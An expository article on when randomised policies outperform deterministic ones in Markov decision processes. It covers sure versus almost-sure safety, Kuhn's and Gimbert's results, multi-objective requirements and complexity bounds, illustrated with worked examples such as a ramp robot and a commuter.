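# When randomised policies beat deterministic ones in Markov decision processes, and whether learned randomised policies can be certified as almost surely safe

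## Policies, chance, and the difference between sure and almost sure

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that makes a sequence of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. In each state the agent picks an available action, and the next state is then drawn from a probability distribution that depends only on the current state and the chosen action. Researchers use MDPs both in reinforcement learning, in which software learns to act from rewards, and in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically. In both fields, they look for good policies, which are rules for choosing actions. A policy may randomise its choice of action. Randomising brings no advantage for a single objective, but some combinations of objectives cannot be achieved without it. Many learned agents randomise simply because they sample their actions from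 a softmax policy, a neural network whose last layer gives every action a probability above zero.

Designers often require such an agent to ensure, with probability one, that nothing bad happens. For some kinds of requirement, holding with probability one is weaker than holding on every possible run, while for others the two are equivalent. A proof about a randomised policy is therefore hard to interpret until the reader knows which kind of requirement it concerns.

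### States, actions and policies

Suppose that a delivery robot stands at the foot of a ramp and has to reach a dock at the top. If it creeps, it reaches the dock half the time and otherwise rolls back to where it was. If it rushes, it reaches the dock nine times in ten and otherwise tips into a ditch. The dock and the ditch are final. The whole MDP has three states, and a reader can draw it as three circles joined by arrows:

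| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Start | creep | Dock (1/2), Start (1/2) |
| Start | rush | Dock (9/10), Ditch (1/10) |
| Dock | wait | Dock (1) |
| Ditch | wait | Ditch (1) |

Formally, an MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function. For each state and each action available there, the transition function gives a probability distribution over next states. A run is an infinite sequence of alternating states and actions in which every transition has positive probability. A history is a finite initial part of a run, ending in a state, such as "Start, creep, Start, rush, Dock".

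*Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) defines a policy (a "strategy" in the paper, as in most of the theory) as a function from histories to probability distributions over the actions available in the last state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on a single action after each history, whereas a randomised one may spread it. The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes that have positive probability. If the robot tosses a fair coin at Start to choose between creeping and rushing, the support of its policy there is {creep, rush}. The support is the same if the robot rushes with a probability of only one in a million.

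A memoryless policy depends only on the current state. "Creep twice, then rush" is not memoryless, because its action at Start depends on how many attempts the robot has made. *Mixing Probabilistic and non-Probabilistic Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Berthon, Guha and Raskin, 2020) represents memory as a set of modes. The current mode and state determine the distribution over actions, and an update rule gives the next mode. Three modes are enough for "creep twice, then rush", so that policy has finite memory. A policy whose probability of rushing shrinks with every attempt needs infinitely many modes.

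Once the agent has settled on a policy, the MDP becomes a purely random process, called the induced Markov chain. Its states are pairs of a mode and a state of the MDP, or just the states of the MDP if the policy is memoryless. The probability of a step in the chain is the sum, over all actions, of the probability of the action times the probability that the action leads to the next state. For the robot with the fair coin, the chain moves from Start to the dock with probability 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 9/10 = 0.7, stays at Start with probability 0.25, and moves to the ditch with probability 0.05. The probability x of ever landing in the ditch therefore satisfies x = 0.05 + 0.25x, which gives x = 1/15.

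### Randomising at every step or only once

The robot just described follows what game theorists call a behavioural policy, because it tosses its coin again on every attempt. It could instead toss the coin once, before it sets out, and then either always creep or always rush. This is a mixed policy, a probability distribution over deterministic policies from which the agent draws one at the start and follows it throughout. With a single toss, the robot ends in the ditch with probability 1/2 · 1/10 = 1/20, compared with 1/15 when it tosses on every attempt.

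Kuhn's theorem, a classical result of game theory, shows that mixed and behavioural policies are equally powerful under perfect recall, which means that the player never forgets what it has observed or which actions it has taken. An agent with unlimited memory in an MDP meets this condition if it can see the states and its own actions. For every mixed policy there is then a behavioural policy that induces exactly the same probability distribution over runs, and vice versa.

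Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, describe how the translation works. From mixed to behavioural, the trick is to condition on the history. The probability of taking action a after history h is

(total weight of the deterministic policies that agree with h and choose a next) ÷ (total weight of the deterministic policies that agree with h).

For the robot that tosses a coin once, both deterministic policies are consistent with the empty history, so it rushes on its first attempt with probability 1/2. After "Start, creep, Start", only "always creep" is consistent with the history, so the robot rushes with probability 0. The equivalent behavioural policy is to toss a coin on the first attempt and creep on all later ones. It leads to the ditch with probability 1/20, the same as the original policy.

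In the other direction, the agent makes all its random choices before it starts. The robot that tosses every time could toss its coin in advance until the first "rush" comes up and count the number n of "creeps" before it. It then follows the deterministic policy "creep n times, then rush", which has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ of being chosen. This mixture contains infinitely many deterministic policies. Main and Randour point out in their 2025 paper that if the process has the agent toss a coin in every round forever, the equivalent mixture has to range over uncountably many.

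For this reason, the equivalence does not hold when memory is finite. The robot needs no memory to toss a coin at each step, but no mixture of finitely many deterministic policies reproduces its policy, because such a mixture cannot contain "creep n times, then rush" for every n. Main and Randour proved in the 2022 paper that finite-memory policies that randomise their actions are strictly more expressive than finite-memory policies that randomise only their starting mode. A finite-memory mixed policy can still be translated into a finite-memory behavioural one, although in some cases the memory has to grow exponentially.

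### Four grades of satisfaction

A specification divides runs into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. For a given policy and initial state, a run is possible if every one of its steps has positive probability, both on the side of the policy and on the side of the environment. Berthon and colleagues distinguish four grades in which a policy can satisfy a specification:

- surely, if every possible run satisfies it;
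- almost surely, if the runs that satisfy it have total probability one;
- with positive probability, if those runs have total probability above zero;
- possibly ("existentially" in their paper), if at least one possible run satisfies it.

Each grade implies the next. The first and last do not depend on the size of any probability. Gaba (2026), in *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, accordingly describes sure satisfaction as satisfaction when one ignores the probabilities and treats the environment as an adversary. If the policy is randomised, the adversary also controls the agent's random choices, because "every possible run" includes runs where those choices turn out badly.

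A policy does not surely satisfy a specification if and only if it possibly violates it, and it does not almost surely satisfy it if and only if it violates it with positive probability. These equivalences hold for a fixed policy, but not for claims about whether some policy satisfies the specification. In the robot's MDP, always creeping surely avoids the ditch and always rushing possibly ends in it, so "some policy surely avoids the ditch" and "some policy possibly ends in the ditch" are both true.

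Repeated coin tosses show the difference between sure and almost sure. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability of seeing no heads in the first n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, which tends to zero, so heads almost surely comes up eventually. It is not sure to come up, because an endless run of tails is possible in the sense that each toss has probability 1/2 of landing tails, even though the whole sequence has probability zero. Likewise, the creeping robot almost surely reaches the dock, but it could in principle roll back forever.

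*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a less obvious example. Someone removes one card from a deck of 52, and a player has to name it. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as she likes, but she may guess only once, and she loses if she never guesses. If she waits to guess until she has seen 51 different cards, she wins with probability one. She does not win surely, because one of the 51 might never turn up, and according to the paper every other strategy also has a losing run.

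### Sure and almost-sure safety coincide

A safety specification requires that the system never reach a bad state, so any violation appears after finitely many steps. If every state in an MDP has finitely many actions and every action has finitely many possible next states, then for any policy and any initial state, a safety specification holds almost surely if and only if it holds surely.

One direction is immediate: if every possible run is safe, the safe runs have probability one. For the other, suppose that some possible run is unsafe. It enters a bad state after some finite number n of steps. Let h = s₀a₀s₁a₁…sₙ be the history up to that point, and let hₖ be the part of it that ends in sₖ. Write π(a | hₖ) for the probability of action a under the policy after hₖ, and δ(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The probability that a run begins with h is

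P(h) = π(a₀ | h₀) · δ(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | h₁) · δ(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · … · π(aₙ₋₁ | hₙ₋₁) · δ(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁).

Every factor is positive because the run is possible, and there are finitely many factors, so their product P(h) is positive. All runs that begin with h are unsafe, so the probability of a violation is at least P(h), and the specification is not almost surely satisfied.

Katoen (2011), in *PCTL Expressiveness*, proves the corresponding statement for Markov chains by proving an equivalent one, that a chain reaches a given set of states with positive probability exactly when some path leads there. His proof covers infinite chains as well as finite ones, so it extends to policies with unlimited memory. The argument does not work for "heads comes up eventually", because heads can still come up after any finite run of tails. Only the infinite all-tails sequence violates that specification,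 and its probability is a product of infinitely many factors of 1/2, which is zero.

Almost-sure safety therefore depends on the support of a policy and not on the sizes of its probabilities. Chatterjee and colleagues observe this about the environment's transition probabilities, and it also applies to the policy's probabilities because they enter P(h) in the same way. If the robot rushes with probability ε on each attempt and otherwise creeps, it lands in the ditch with probability ε/(5 + 5ε). This is 1 in 5,005 for ε = 1/1000 and about 1 in 5 million for ε = 1/1,000,000, and it is zero only when ε = 0.

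The importance of a small positive probability depends on how often the agent takes the risk. A robot with ε = 1/1000 that makes 5,005 deliveries has about a 63 percent chance of ending up in the ditch. Reducing ε over time lowers the risk considerably. If the robot uses ε = 1/10 on its first delivery, 1/100 on its second and so on, the total probability of ever landing in the ditch stays below 1/45, even over infinitely many deliveries. An engineer might well accept that risk, but the robot is still not almost surely safe, because the probability is above zero.

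The lemma also gives a simple test for almost-sure safety in a finite MDP. The test starts with all the states that are not bad and repeatedly deletes every state in which each available action could lead outside the current set, until nothing changes. Each remaining state has at least one action that is certain to keep the agent inside the remaining set. A policy that starts in this set is almost surely safe exactly when, after every possible history, its support contains only such actions. For the robot, the remaining set is {Start, Dock}, and the only such action at Start is to creep.

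Theorists often use a weaker notion than almost-sure satisfaction, calling a specification limit-sure if, for every ε > 0, some policy satisfies it with probability at least 1 − ε. Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate this with a deck to which someone has added a duplicate of one card. A player who samples for a long time and then names the card she has seen most often is very probably right, and her chance of being right grows the longer she samples but never reaches one. For safety in an ordinary MDP, however, the notions are equivalent. *Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) states as a known fact that a safety objective is achievable surely, almost surely and limit-surely under exactly the same conditions. The deletion procedure shows why. In a state deleted in round k, every action has at least some minimum probability p of leading to a state that is bad or was deleted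 earlier, so any policy that starts there fails with probability at least pᵏ. If the robot could not creep, for instance, Start would be deleted in the first round and the probability of failure would be at least 1/10.

Specifications other than safety sometimes depend only on supports too, but under narrower conditions. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that whether a finite-memory policy almost surely satisfies a parity specification depends only on which transitions are possible. Parity specifications are a broad class that includes "eventually reach the dock" and "visit the dock infinitely often". A finite-memory policy induces a finite chain, and a run of a finite chain almost surely enters a group of states that it can no longer leave and visits each of them infinitely often. The possible transitions determine which groups have this property. The creeping robot would reach the dock almost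 surely even if each attempt succeeded only one time in a thousand.

With infinitely many states or modes, the sizes of the probabilities matter. Katoen shows this with a chain that has one parameter p. It can be pictured as a walker on the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, who steps away from 0 with probability p and towards it otherwise. If p is at most 1/2, the walker reaches 0 almost surely. If p is 3/4, a walker who starts at 1 reaches 0 with probability only 1/3, although the possible steps are the same. A policy with infinite memory can produce the same effect. An agent that presses a button with probability 1/2 at every step will press it eventually with probability one. An agent that presses it with probability 1/(n + 1)² at step n has an even chance of never pressing it, although both agents have the same support at every step. For safety, the policy's memory does not need to be finite.

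### Continuous draws

The proof of the lemma requires every possible step to have positive probability. This is guaranteed if the actions and successors are finite in number or form a countable list, but not if they form a continuous range. Suppose the agent draws a steering angle uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1, and the vehicle crashes if the number is exactly one half. The probability of drawing a number from an interval is the interval's length. One half lies inside arbitrarily short intervals, so its probability is zero. The agent therefore avoids it almost surely, even over an infinite sequence of draws, because countably many events of probability zero have probability zero together. The agent does not surely avoid it, because one half is as possible as any other number in the range.

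The violation here is visible after a single step, so the half of the proof that concerns finite histories still works, but the factors are no longer all positive. The earlier definition of support also fails, because no individual number has positive probability and the support would be empty. Mathematicians instead define the support of a continuous distribution as the set of points whose every neighbourhood has positive probability, which here is the whole interval.

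Sure satisfaction is somewhat arbitrary in this setting. A uniform draw from the interval gives every event the same probability whether or not the point 1/2 is removed, but the draw surely avoids 1/2 only if the point is removed. Whether a specification holds surely therefore depends on which outcomes the modeller lists as possible, not just on the probabilities.

The exception is narrow in practice because bad outcomes seldom occupy a single point. If the vehicle crashes for every number between 0.49 and 0.51, a single draw causes a crash with probability 0.02, and a hundred independent draws cause at least one with probability about 0.87. Computers also draw from a finite set of numbers rather than from all the reals. A typical random number generator returns one of the 2⁵³ equally spaced values from 0 up to, but not including, 1. One half is among them and comes up about once in nine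 quadrillion draws, so the lemma applies again to the program that actually runs.

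## Two goals that no deterministic policy can both keep possible

An agent that only has to stay safe doesn't need to randomise, but there are combinations of goals that no deterministic policy can meet. Berthon and colleagues study policies that must meet several requirements at once, each at one of the four grades, and give an example with three states. At s₀ the agent can take action a, which always leads to s₁, or action b, which always leads to s₂. It then stays there forever.

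The example uses two parity conditions. A parity condition gives each state a whole number, its priority, and a run satisfies the condition if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Every run of this MDP leaves s₀ at once and never returns, so only the priorities of s₁ and s₂ matter:

| State | Priority under condition 1 | Priority under condition 2 | Result of staying there |
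|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0 | 1 | satisfies condition 1 only |
| s₂ | 1 | 0 | satisfies condition 2 only |

Suppose the agent has to satisfy each of conditions 1 and 2 with positive probability. A deterministic policy fixes one action at s₀. If that action is a, condition 2 has probability zero, and if it is b, condition 1 has probability zero. Memory does not help, because the agent makes its only real choice at the start, when it has nothing to remember. But if the agent takes a with probability α strictly between 0 and 1, and b otherwise, it satisfies condition 1 with probability α and condition 2 with probability 1 − α, which are both positive.

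An official who has one flat to allocate and two equally deserving families is in the same position. Any fixed choice leaves one family with no chance, whereas a lottery gives each some chance. The lottery still houses only one family, just as each run of the MDP satisfies at most one of the two conditions. No deterministic policy meets the requirement, even if α is as small as one in a million.

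### Why a single goal never needs a coin

An agent with only one goal never needs to randomise. Hugo Gimbert proved this in *Randomized Strategies are Useless in Markov Decision Processes* for arbitrary payoffs, where a payoff is a number attached to each run. Restricting the agent to deterministic policies changes neither the best value it can achieve nor whether it can win almost surely or with positive probability. *Randomness for Free* (Chatterjee, Doyen, Gimbert and colleagues, 2010) proves the corresponding result for specifications, using an averaging argument.

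Suppose that the robot on the ramp follows some randomised policy σ. As in the translation from behavioural to mixed policies, it can make its random choices before it sets out. It writes down an endless list x of numbers x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, each drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. At step n it creeps if xₙ is at most the probability with which σ would creep after the current history, and rushes otherwise. Once the list is on paper, the robot follows a deterministic policy σₓ. The probability that σ satisfies a specification φ is therefore an average:

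P(φ under σ) = average over all lists x of P(φ under σₓ).

An average cannot be larger than every number in it, so at least one list must give a deterministic policy that satisfies φ with at least as high a probability as σ does.

If σ tosses a fair coin on every attempt, the lists produce the familiar mixture of policies "creep n times, then rush". These policies end in the ditch with probabilities 1/10, 1/20, 1/40 and so on. Weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, these probabilities average 1/20 + 1/80 + 1/320 + … = 1/15, which agrees with the figure from the induced Markov chain. The policy that rushes at once does worse than this average, and all the others do better.

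The proof is technical because there are uncountably many lists, which makes the average an integral. Chatterjee and colleagues write the environment's chance moves as a second list y, so that x and y together determine the whole run. They check that this construction gives every finite history the same probability as the original policy. Fubini's theorem then lets them average over y first, with x fixed, and then over x. The average over y is the probability of φ under σₓ.

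The result covers almost-sure and positive-probability satisfaction as well as maximum probabilities. If σ satisfies φ with probability one, so does some σₓ, and the same holds for probability above zero. Donald Martin's 1998 theorem on infinite games already implied that deterministic policies in an MDP can come arbitrarily close to the best probability available to randomised ones. Chatterjee and colleagues added that whenever a randomised policy attains that probability exactly, a deterministic one does too.

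They also extended the result to partial observation, where the agent sees only some features of the current state and must act the same way after any two histories it cannot tell apart. If σ meets this condition, so does σₓ, because the entry xₙ depends only on how many steps the agent has taken. However, the agent needs memory to follow σₓ. Even if σ depends only on the current observation, σₓ may act differently on two visits to the same state because it uses a different entry of the list each time. The argument therefore does not apply to an agent that cannot count its steps.

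The argument also fails against an opponent. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a game in which a player repeatedly has to act in one of two situations that look identical to her but require different actions, and her opponent chooses which one arises. For any deterministic policy, some opponent always presents the situation in which her next action is wrong. If she picks her action by flipping a fair coin, she is right half the time whatever the opponent does, so she almost surely wins eventually. Randomising in this way again averages over deterministic policies, but a guarantee against all opponents is a worst case, and each deterministic policy has its own worst opponent. The worst case of the average can therefore be better than the worst case of every policy in it. This cannot happen in an MDP, because the environment's probabilities are fixed in advance.

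### Which combinations need one

The averaging argument also helps to separate combinations of requirements that may need randomisation from those that never do. The classification below is derived from that argument and is not a theorem of Berthon and colleagues, but their examples provide a test for it.

Suppose a randomised policy σ meets finitely many sure and almost-sure requirements and one positive-probability requirement. We draw a list x at random and consider σₓ.

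- Apart from lists of total probability zero, σₓ takes only actions that σ might take. All its possible runs are then possible runs of σ, so it meets the sure requirements.
- The probabilities with which the policies σₓ violate an almost-sure requirement average to zero. None of them is negative, so they are all zero, again apart from lists of total probability zero.
- The probabilities with which they satisfy the remaining requirement average to more than zero, so they are above zero for a set of lists that has positive probability.

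The exceptions have total probability zero, so a set of positive probability must contain at least one list that is not an exception. That list passes all the tests, and the agent can follow the corresponding deterministic policy.

The argument fails when there is a second positive-probability requirement. For each goal, the set of lists that achieve it has positive probability, but the two sets need not overlap. In the three-state MDP, the agent goes to s₁ if x₀ ≤ α and to s₂ otherwise, so no list achieves both goals.

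A possibility requirement is met if at least one possible run is of the right kind. If an agent has one possibility requirement and the rest are sure requirements, it doesn't need to randomise. It picks a run of σ that meets the possibility requirement and takes the actions on that run for as long as the environment stays on it. If the environment leaves the run, the agent continues with any actions that σ allows.

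Even a single possibility requirement, combined with an almost-sure one, can force an agent to randomise. Berthon and colleagues prove this with an agent that can either stay at home or make a trip, after which it always returns. It must almost surely make only finitely many trips, yet a run with infinitely many trips must remain possible. The environment is deterministic, so a deterministic policy produces exactly one run, which cannot contain both finitely and infinitely many trips. The agent can succeed by tossing a coin each time it is at home until the first tails. It makes a trip after each heads and stays at home for good after the tails, which takes one bit of memory. This policy meets both requirements because tails almost surely comes up eventually, while an endless sequence of heads remains possible.

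The derivation does not cover this case because only the outcome "heads forever" yields infinitely many trips. That outcome has probability zero, so it can be one of the exceptions to the almost-sure requirement. This problem does not arise when some finite history is enough to fulfil the possibility requirement, as with "reach the dock", because the requirement is then equivalent to achieving the goal with positive probability.

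For agents with unlimited memory, the results are as follows:

| Requirements on one policy | Is a deterministic policy always enough? |
|---|---|
| Sure and almost-sure, any finite number | Yes |
| The same, plus one positive-probability requirement | Yes |
| Sure, plus one possibility requirement | Yes |
| Almost-sure, plus one possibility requirement | No: finitely many trips almost surely, infinitely many possibly |
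| Two positive-probability or two possibility requirements | No: the three-state MDP |

When positive-probability requirements call for randomisation, one random draw at the start is enough. Berthon and colleagues show that if each of k such requirements can individually be met alongside the sure and almost-sure ones, then all k can be met together with them. The agent takes one suitable policy for each requirement, picks one uniformly at random and follows it throughout. The sure and almost-sure requirements hold whichever policy it picks, and each of the others holds with positive probability because the agent picks the matching policy with probability 1/k. By the derivation above, each of the k policies can be deterministic. Kuhn's theorem gives an equivalent policy that randomises step by step instead of once at the start.

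The same draw can include possibility requirements, but the policies that meet them may have to keep randomising. Berthon and colleagues generalise the trip-making agent to one that follows a run satisfying the possibility requirement and all the sure ones, and tosses a coin before every step. At the first heads, or as soon as the environment departs from the run, the agent switches permanently to a policy that meets the sure and almost-sure requirements. It switches with probability one, but the run on which it never switches remains possible.

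Main and Randour note that deterministic policies also do not suffice in general when an agent has to reach targets for several expected payoffs at once.

### Letting the environment toss the coin

A "no" in the table means that at least one MDP requires a randomised policy, though others may not. If the environment is random, a deterministic policy can often use that randomness instead. Suppose that before the agent reaches s₀ in the three-state example, the environment sends it through a red room or a blue room with probability 1/2 each. The agent can then take a after the red room and b after the blue one. This deterministic policy satisfies each condition with probability 1/2. Similarly, the official could give the flat to whichever family's application arrives first in the post.

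The agent needs one bit of memory to do this. Both histories lead to s₀, so a memoryless deterministic policy would take the same action after both. The environment's coin need not be fair, because the requirements are only that certain probabilities be positive. But the agent must see the outcome before it chooses at s₀, so a red or blue room visited afterwards would not help.

Chance in the environment can also replace the trip-making agent's repeated tosses. If every trip ends with a return by one of two roads, each with probability 1/2, the agent can set out again whenever it returns by the first road and stay home for good once it returns by the second. Computer programs commonly get randomness from their environment in much the same way. A program that seeds its random number generator from the clock is itself deterministic, and its randomness comes from when someone happens to start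 it.

### Endless memory without a coin

A combination of requirements can also require infinite memory without requiring randomisation. *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Berthon, Randour and Raskin, 2017) gives an example, using an MDP with one sure and one almost-sure parity condition. The MDP works like a server that can attempt backups over a free connection, which succeeds with probability 1/2, or a paid line, which always succeeds. The server must surely make infinitely many backups and almost surely use the paid line only finitely often.

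No policy surely meets both requirements. The free connection might fail every time, and on that run the server either stops making backups or pays infinitely often. The policy in the paper proceeds in rounds that grow longer. In a simple version, the server makes up to i free attempts in round i. If one succeeds, the round ends. If all fail, the server pays for one backup, and then the round ends. Every round includes a backup, so every possible run contains infinitely many. The server pays in round i with probability 1/2ⁱ, so the expected number of payments over all rounds is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. A quantity with a finite expectation is almost surely finite, so the server almost surely stops paying eventually.

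Finite memory is not enough. If a policy with finitely many modes could make free attempts through a long enough series of failures without paying, it would return to an earlier combination of mode and state. It could then repeat the same loop forever while the connection kept failing, which would be a possible run with only finitely many backups. The policy must therefore pay after at most some fixed number N of consecutive failures. At any time, the next N free attempts all fail with probability 1/2ᴺ, so the server almost surely pays infinitely often. Randomising does not help, because a sure requirement must hold for every outcome of the policy's own coin flips.

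The distinction matters little in practice if the server's owner can tolerate rare payments. A server that always gives up after twenty failures pays in about one round in a million. Infinite memory is also not hard to implement here, because the program stores only the number of the current round and the number of attempts so far, and the space they need grows only logarithmically.

The policy with growing rounds is deterministic, as expected from the derivation for sure and almost-sure requirements. It can also meet a positive-probability requirement at the same time. The probability that the server never pays is (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)…, or about 0.29. It rises to about 0.998 if the first round allows ten attempts, the second eleven, and so on. Berthon and colleagues use a product of the same form in their 2020 paper to combine a sure, an almost-sure and a positive-probability condition.

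Combining the two examples gives a problem that requires a policy with both randomisation and infinite memory. The agent first chooses irrevocably between two servers, each of which must have a positive probability of being chosen, and then has to run the chosen server under the backup requirements.

### Deciding whether a suitable policy exists

Given an MDP, a starting state and a set of requirements, how much computation does it take to decide whether any policy meets them all? Berthon and colleagues answer this for parity conditions at all four grades:

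| Requirements | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Almost-sure, positive-probability and possibility requirements, all to be met | P | P |
| The same, plus one sure requirement | NP ∩ coNP | as hard as parity games |
| The same, plus any number of sure requirements | Pᴺᴾ | coNP |
| Any combination built with "and", "or" and "not" | NPᴺᴾ | NP and coNP |

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. Pᴺᴾ contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it can call a subroutine that answers NP questions in one step. NPᴺᴾ is defined like NP, except that the proof checker can also call such a subroutine. It belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

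Without sure requirements, the algorithm can rely on end-components, which are sets of states in which the agent can remain forever and travel from any state to any other. Under every policy, the states a run visits infinitely often form an end-component with probability one, so the algorithm only has to find end-components with suitable priorities and check whether the agent can reach them.

Sure requirements make the problem harder because the algorithm has to solve a game against the environment. With one sure parity condition, this is a parity game, in which two players move a token around a graph and one of them wins if the highest priority that recurs forever is even. No polynomial-time algorithm for parity games was known when the paper appeared in 2020. However, a 2017 algorithm solves them in quasi-polynomial time, which grows only slightly faster than any polynomial, so the problem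 in the second row of the table can also be solved in quasi-polynomial time.

Randomisation simplifies the search because one random draw at the start can combine separate policies. The algorithm first removes every state from which the agent cannot meet the sure and almost-sure requirements. It can then test each positive-probability and possibility requirement separately instead of looking for a single policy that meets them all.

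Joining requirements with "or" adds a different kind of difficulty, because someone has to choose which ones to meet. Berthon and colleagues prove NP-hardness by encoding logical formulas. For each variable they create one state for "true" and one for "false", and they require the agent to keep returning to exactly one of the two. A policy that meets these requirements corresponds to a truth assignment, and a further requirement ensures that the assignment makes the formula true.

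Earlier research studied similar questions using probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), whose formulas set thresholds for the probabilities of events and can be nested. With arbitrary thresholds, no algorithm can decide in general whether an MDP has a policy that makes a given formula true. The qualitative fragment of PCTL allows only comparisons with 0 and 1, which correspond to the positive-probability and almost-sure grades. For example, a formula in this fragment can require that the robot has a positive probability of reaching a state from which it almost surely reaches the dock.

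*Controller Synthesis and Verification for Markov Decision Processes with Qualitative Branching Time Objectives* (Brázdil, Forejt and Kučera, 2008) proved that finding policies for this fragment is EXPTIME-complete. Its algorithm takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP but exponential in the length of the formula. For a richer logic, qualitative PECTL*, the dependence on the formula is doubly exponential. The paper also showed that if any policy achieves a formula of this logic, so does one whose memory consists of finitely many modes and a single counter. Such a policy may need infinitely many memory states, but a program can run it by storing the current mode and one integer that can grow without limit.

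Berthon and colleagues attribute the exponential complexity to PCTL's compactness, since a short formula can express a complicated requirement. Unlike PCTL, their own framework has no nesting, which keeps the complexity lower, but it can express sure and possible satisfaction, which PCTL cannot.

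## A commuter who must be punctual and quick on average

The requirements in the previous section depended only on whether a probability was above zero. Requirements often set numerical thresholds instead, such as a minimum probability of success or a maximum expected cost. Main and Randour (2025) give the example of a commuter during a rail strike who wants to reach work within 40 minutes with a probability above 90 percent and to keep her expected travel time below 27 minutes.

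The travel times come from Main and Randour (2024), *A Single Dice Roll to Satisfy All Goals*. The bicycle always takes 30 minutes. If the commuter tries the train, it runs with probability 1/4 and gets her to work in 10 minutes. If it doesn't run, she is back at home after 5 minutes and can choose again.

Each time she is at home, her history consists only of the number of trains that have failed. A deterministic policy is therefore just a number ℓ: she tries up to ℓ trains and then cycles. If Tₗ is the expected travel time, then T₀ = 30 and

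Tₗ = 1/4 · 10 + 3/4 · (5 + Tₗ₋₁),

which gives Tₗ = 25 + 5 · (3/4)ˡ. Each further attempt at the train lowers the average. Punctuality behaves differently. After two failures the bicycle still gets her to work in exactly 40 minutes, but after three it is too late to cycle, and she is on time only if one of the first seven trains runs.

| Policy | Probability of arriving on time | Expected time in minutes |
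|---|---|---|
| Cycle at once | 1 | 30 |
| One train, then cycle | 1 | 28.75 |
| Two trains, then cycle | 1 | 27.81 |
| Three trains, then cycle | 0.58 | 27.11 |
| Four trains, then cycle | 0.68 | 26.58 |
| Seven trains, then cycle | 0.87 | 25.67 |
| Trains only | 0.87 | 25 |

No deterministic policy meets both requirements. The three policies that give up after at most two trains are too slow, and all the others are on time with probability at most 0.87. But if she tosses a fair coin to choose between "trains only" and "two trains, then cycle", she is on time with probability 0.93 and needs 26.4 minutes on average. Any probability of choosing "trains only" between 0.29 and 0.75 meets both requirements.

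Both policies begin with two trains, so she can wait until both have failed before tossing the coin. On 7 days out of 16 she never needs to toss it. She does, however, need to count the failed trains. If she cannot remember how many have failed and takes the train with the same probability q on every attempt, her average falls below 27 minutes only if q is above 6/7, and she is then late at least 13 percent of the time.

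### The shape of the achievable set

Each policy corresponds to a point, with the probability of arriving on time on the horizontal axis and the expected time on the vertical one. The point for a mixture is the weighted average of the points for its members, so varying the weights on two policies traces the straight line between their points. The set of all achievable points is therefore convex, meaning it contains the line between any two of its points.

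For the commuter, the set is a quadrilateral. Its corners are "cycle at once" at (1, 30), "two trains, then cycle" at (1, 27.81), "trains only" at (0.87, 25) and "three trains, then cycle" at (0.58, 27.11). The other deterministic policies lie on its edges or inside it. The commuter wants a point as far to the right and as low as possible, so the only policies worth considering are on the edge from "trains only" to "two trains, then cycle". These points are called Pareto-optimal because no payoff can improve unless another gets worse. A policy on this edge that is on time exactly 90 percent of the time averages 25.7 minutes.

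Main and Randour prove a general version for an agent with d payoffs, each with a finite expectation under every policy. Any list of expected payoffs that some policy achieves is exactly a weighted average of the lists achieved by at most d + 1 deterministic policies. Mixing at most d deterministic policies is enough to do at least as well on every payoff.

The first number comes from Carathéodory's theorem: every point in the convex hull of a set in d dimensions is a weighted average of at most d + 1 points of the set. In the plane, three points suffice because every point of a polygon lies in a triangle formed by three of its corners. The second number comes from moving the point in a direction that improves every payoff until it reaches the boundary of the hull. It then lies on a flat face with at most d − 1 dimensions, where d points suffice. The commuter has two payoffs, so two policies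 are enough.

The agent also seldom has to randomise. It can follow the translation in Kuhn's theorem and randomise only when the policies that fit its history disagree about the next action. Each random choice rules out at least one policy, so an agent that starts with d + 1 policies randomises at most d times on any run.

The harder part of the proof is showing that finitely many policies suffice, since the averaging argument in the previous section uses uncountably many. If the target point lies on the boundary of the achievable set, it maximises some weighted sum of the payoffs. Main and Randour keep only the points that maximise the same sum, which form a set of lower dimension, and repeat the step there. After at most d rounds, the target is no longer on the boundary of the remaining set, and a mixture of deterministic policies can reach it.

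This procedure relies on a result about payoffs ranked in strict priority, where the agent maximises the first payoff and uses the second only to break ties. If all expectations are finite, for every randomised policy there is a deterministic one that ranks at least as high. A commuter who puts punctuality strictly before speed takes up to two trains and then cycles, and one who puts speed first takes only trains, so neither needs to randomise. Randomisation helps the original commuter because she is willing to trade some punctuality for speed. Main's *The Many Faces of Strategy Complexity* names two uses of randomisation, balancing different goals and hiding one's intentions from others. Only the first applies in an MDP, because there are no other agents.

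Both results can fail when an expectation is infinite. Main and Randour's example is like a machine that pays one coin per press. The agent may leave at any time but cannot come back. Its goal is to leave with probability one and, subject to that, to collect as many coins as possible on average. A deterministic agent either leaves with a finite number of coins or never leaves. A randomised agent can leave after 1, 2, 4, 8, … presses with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …. It leaves almost surely, and its expected winnings are 1/2 + 2/4 + 4/8 + … = ∞. No finite mixture of deterministic policies that leaves almost surely has infinite expected winnings, but the expected winnings of such mixtures can exceed any given number. Main and Randour show that finite mixtures can approximate any achievable payoffs in this way as long as the expectations are well defined.

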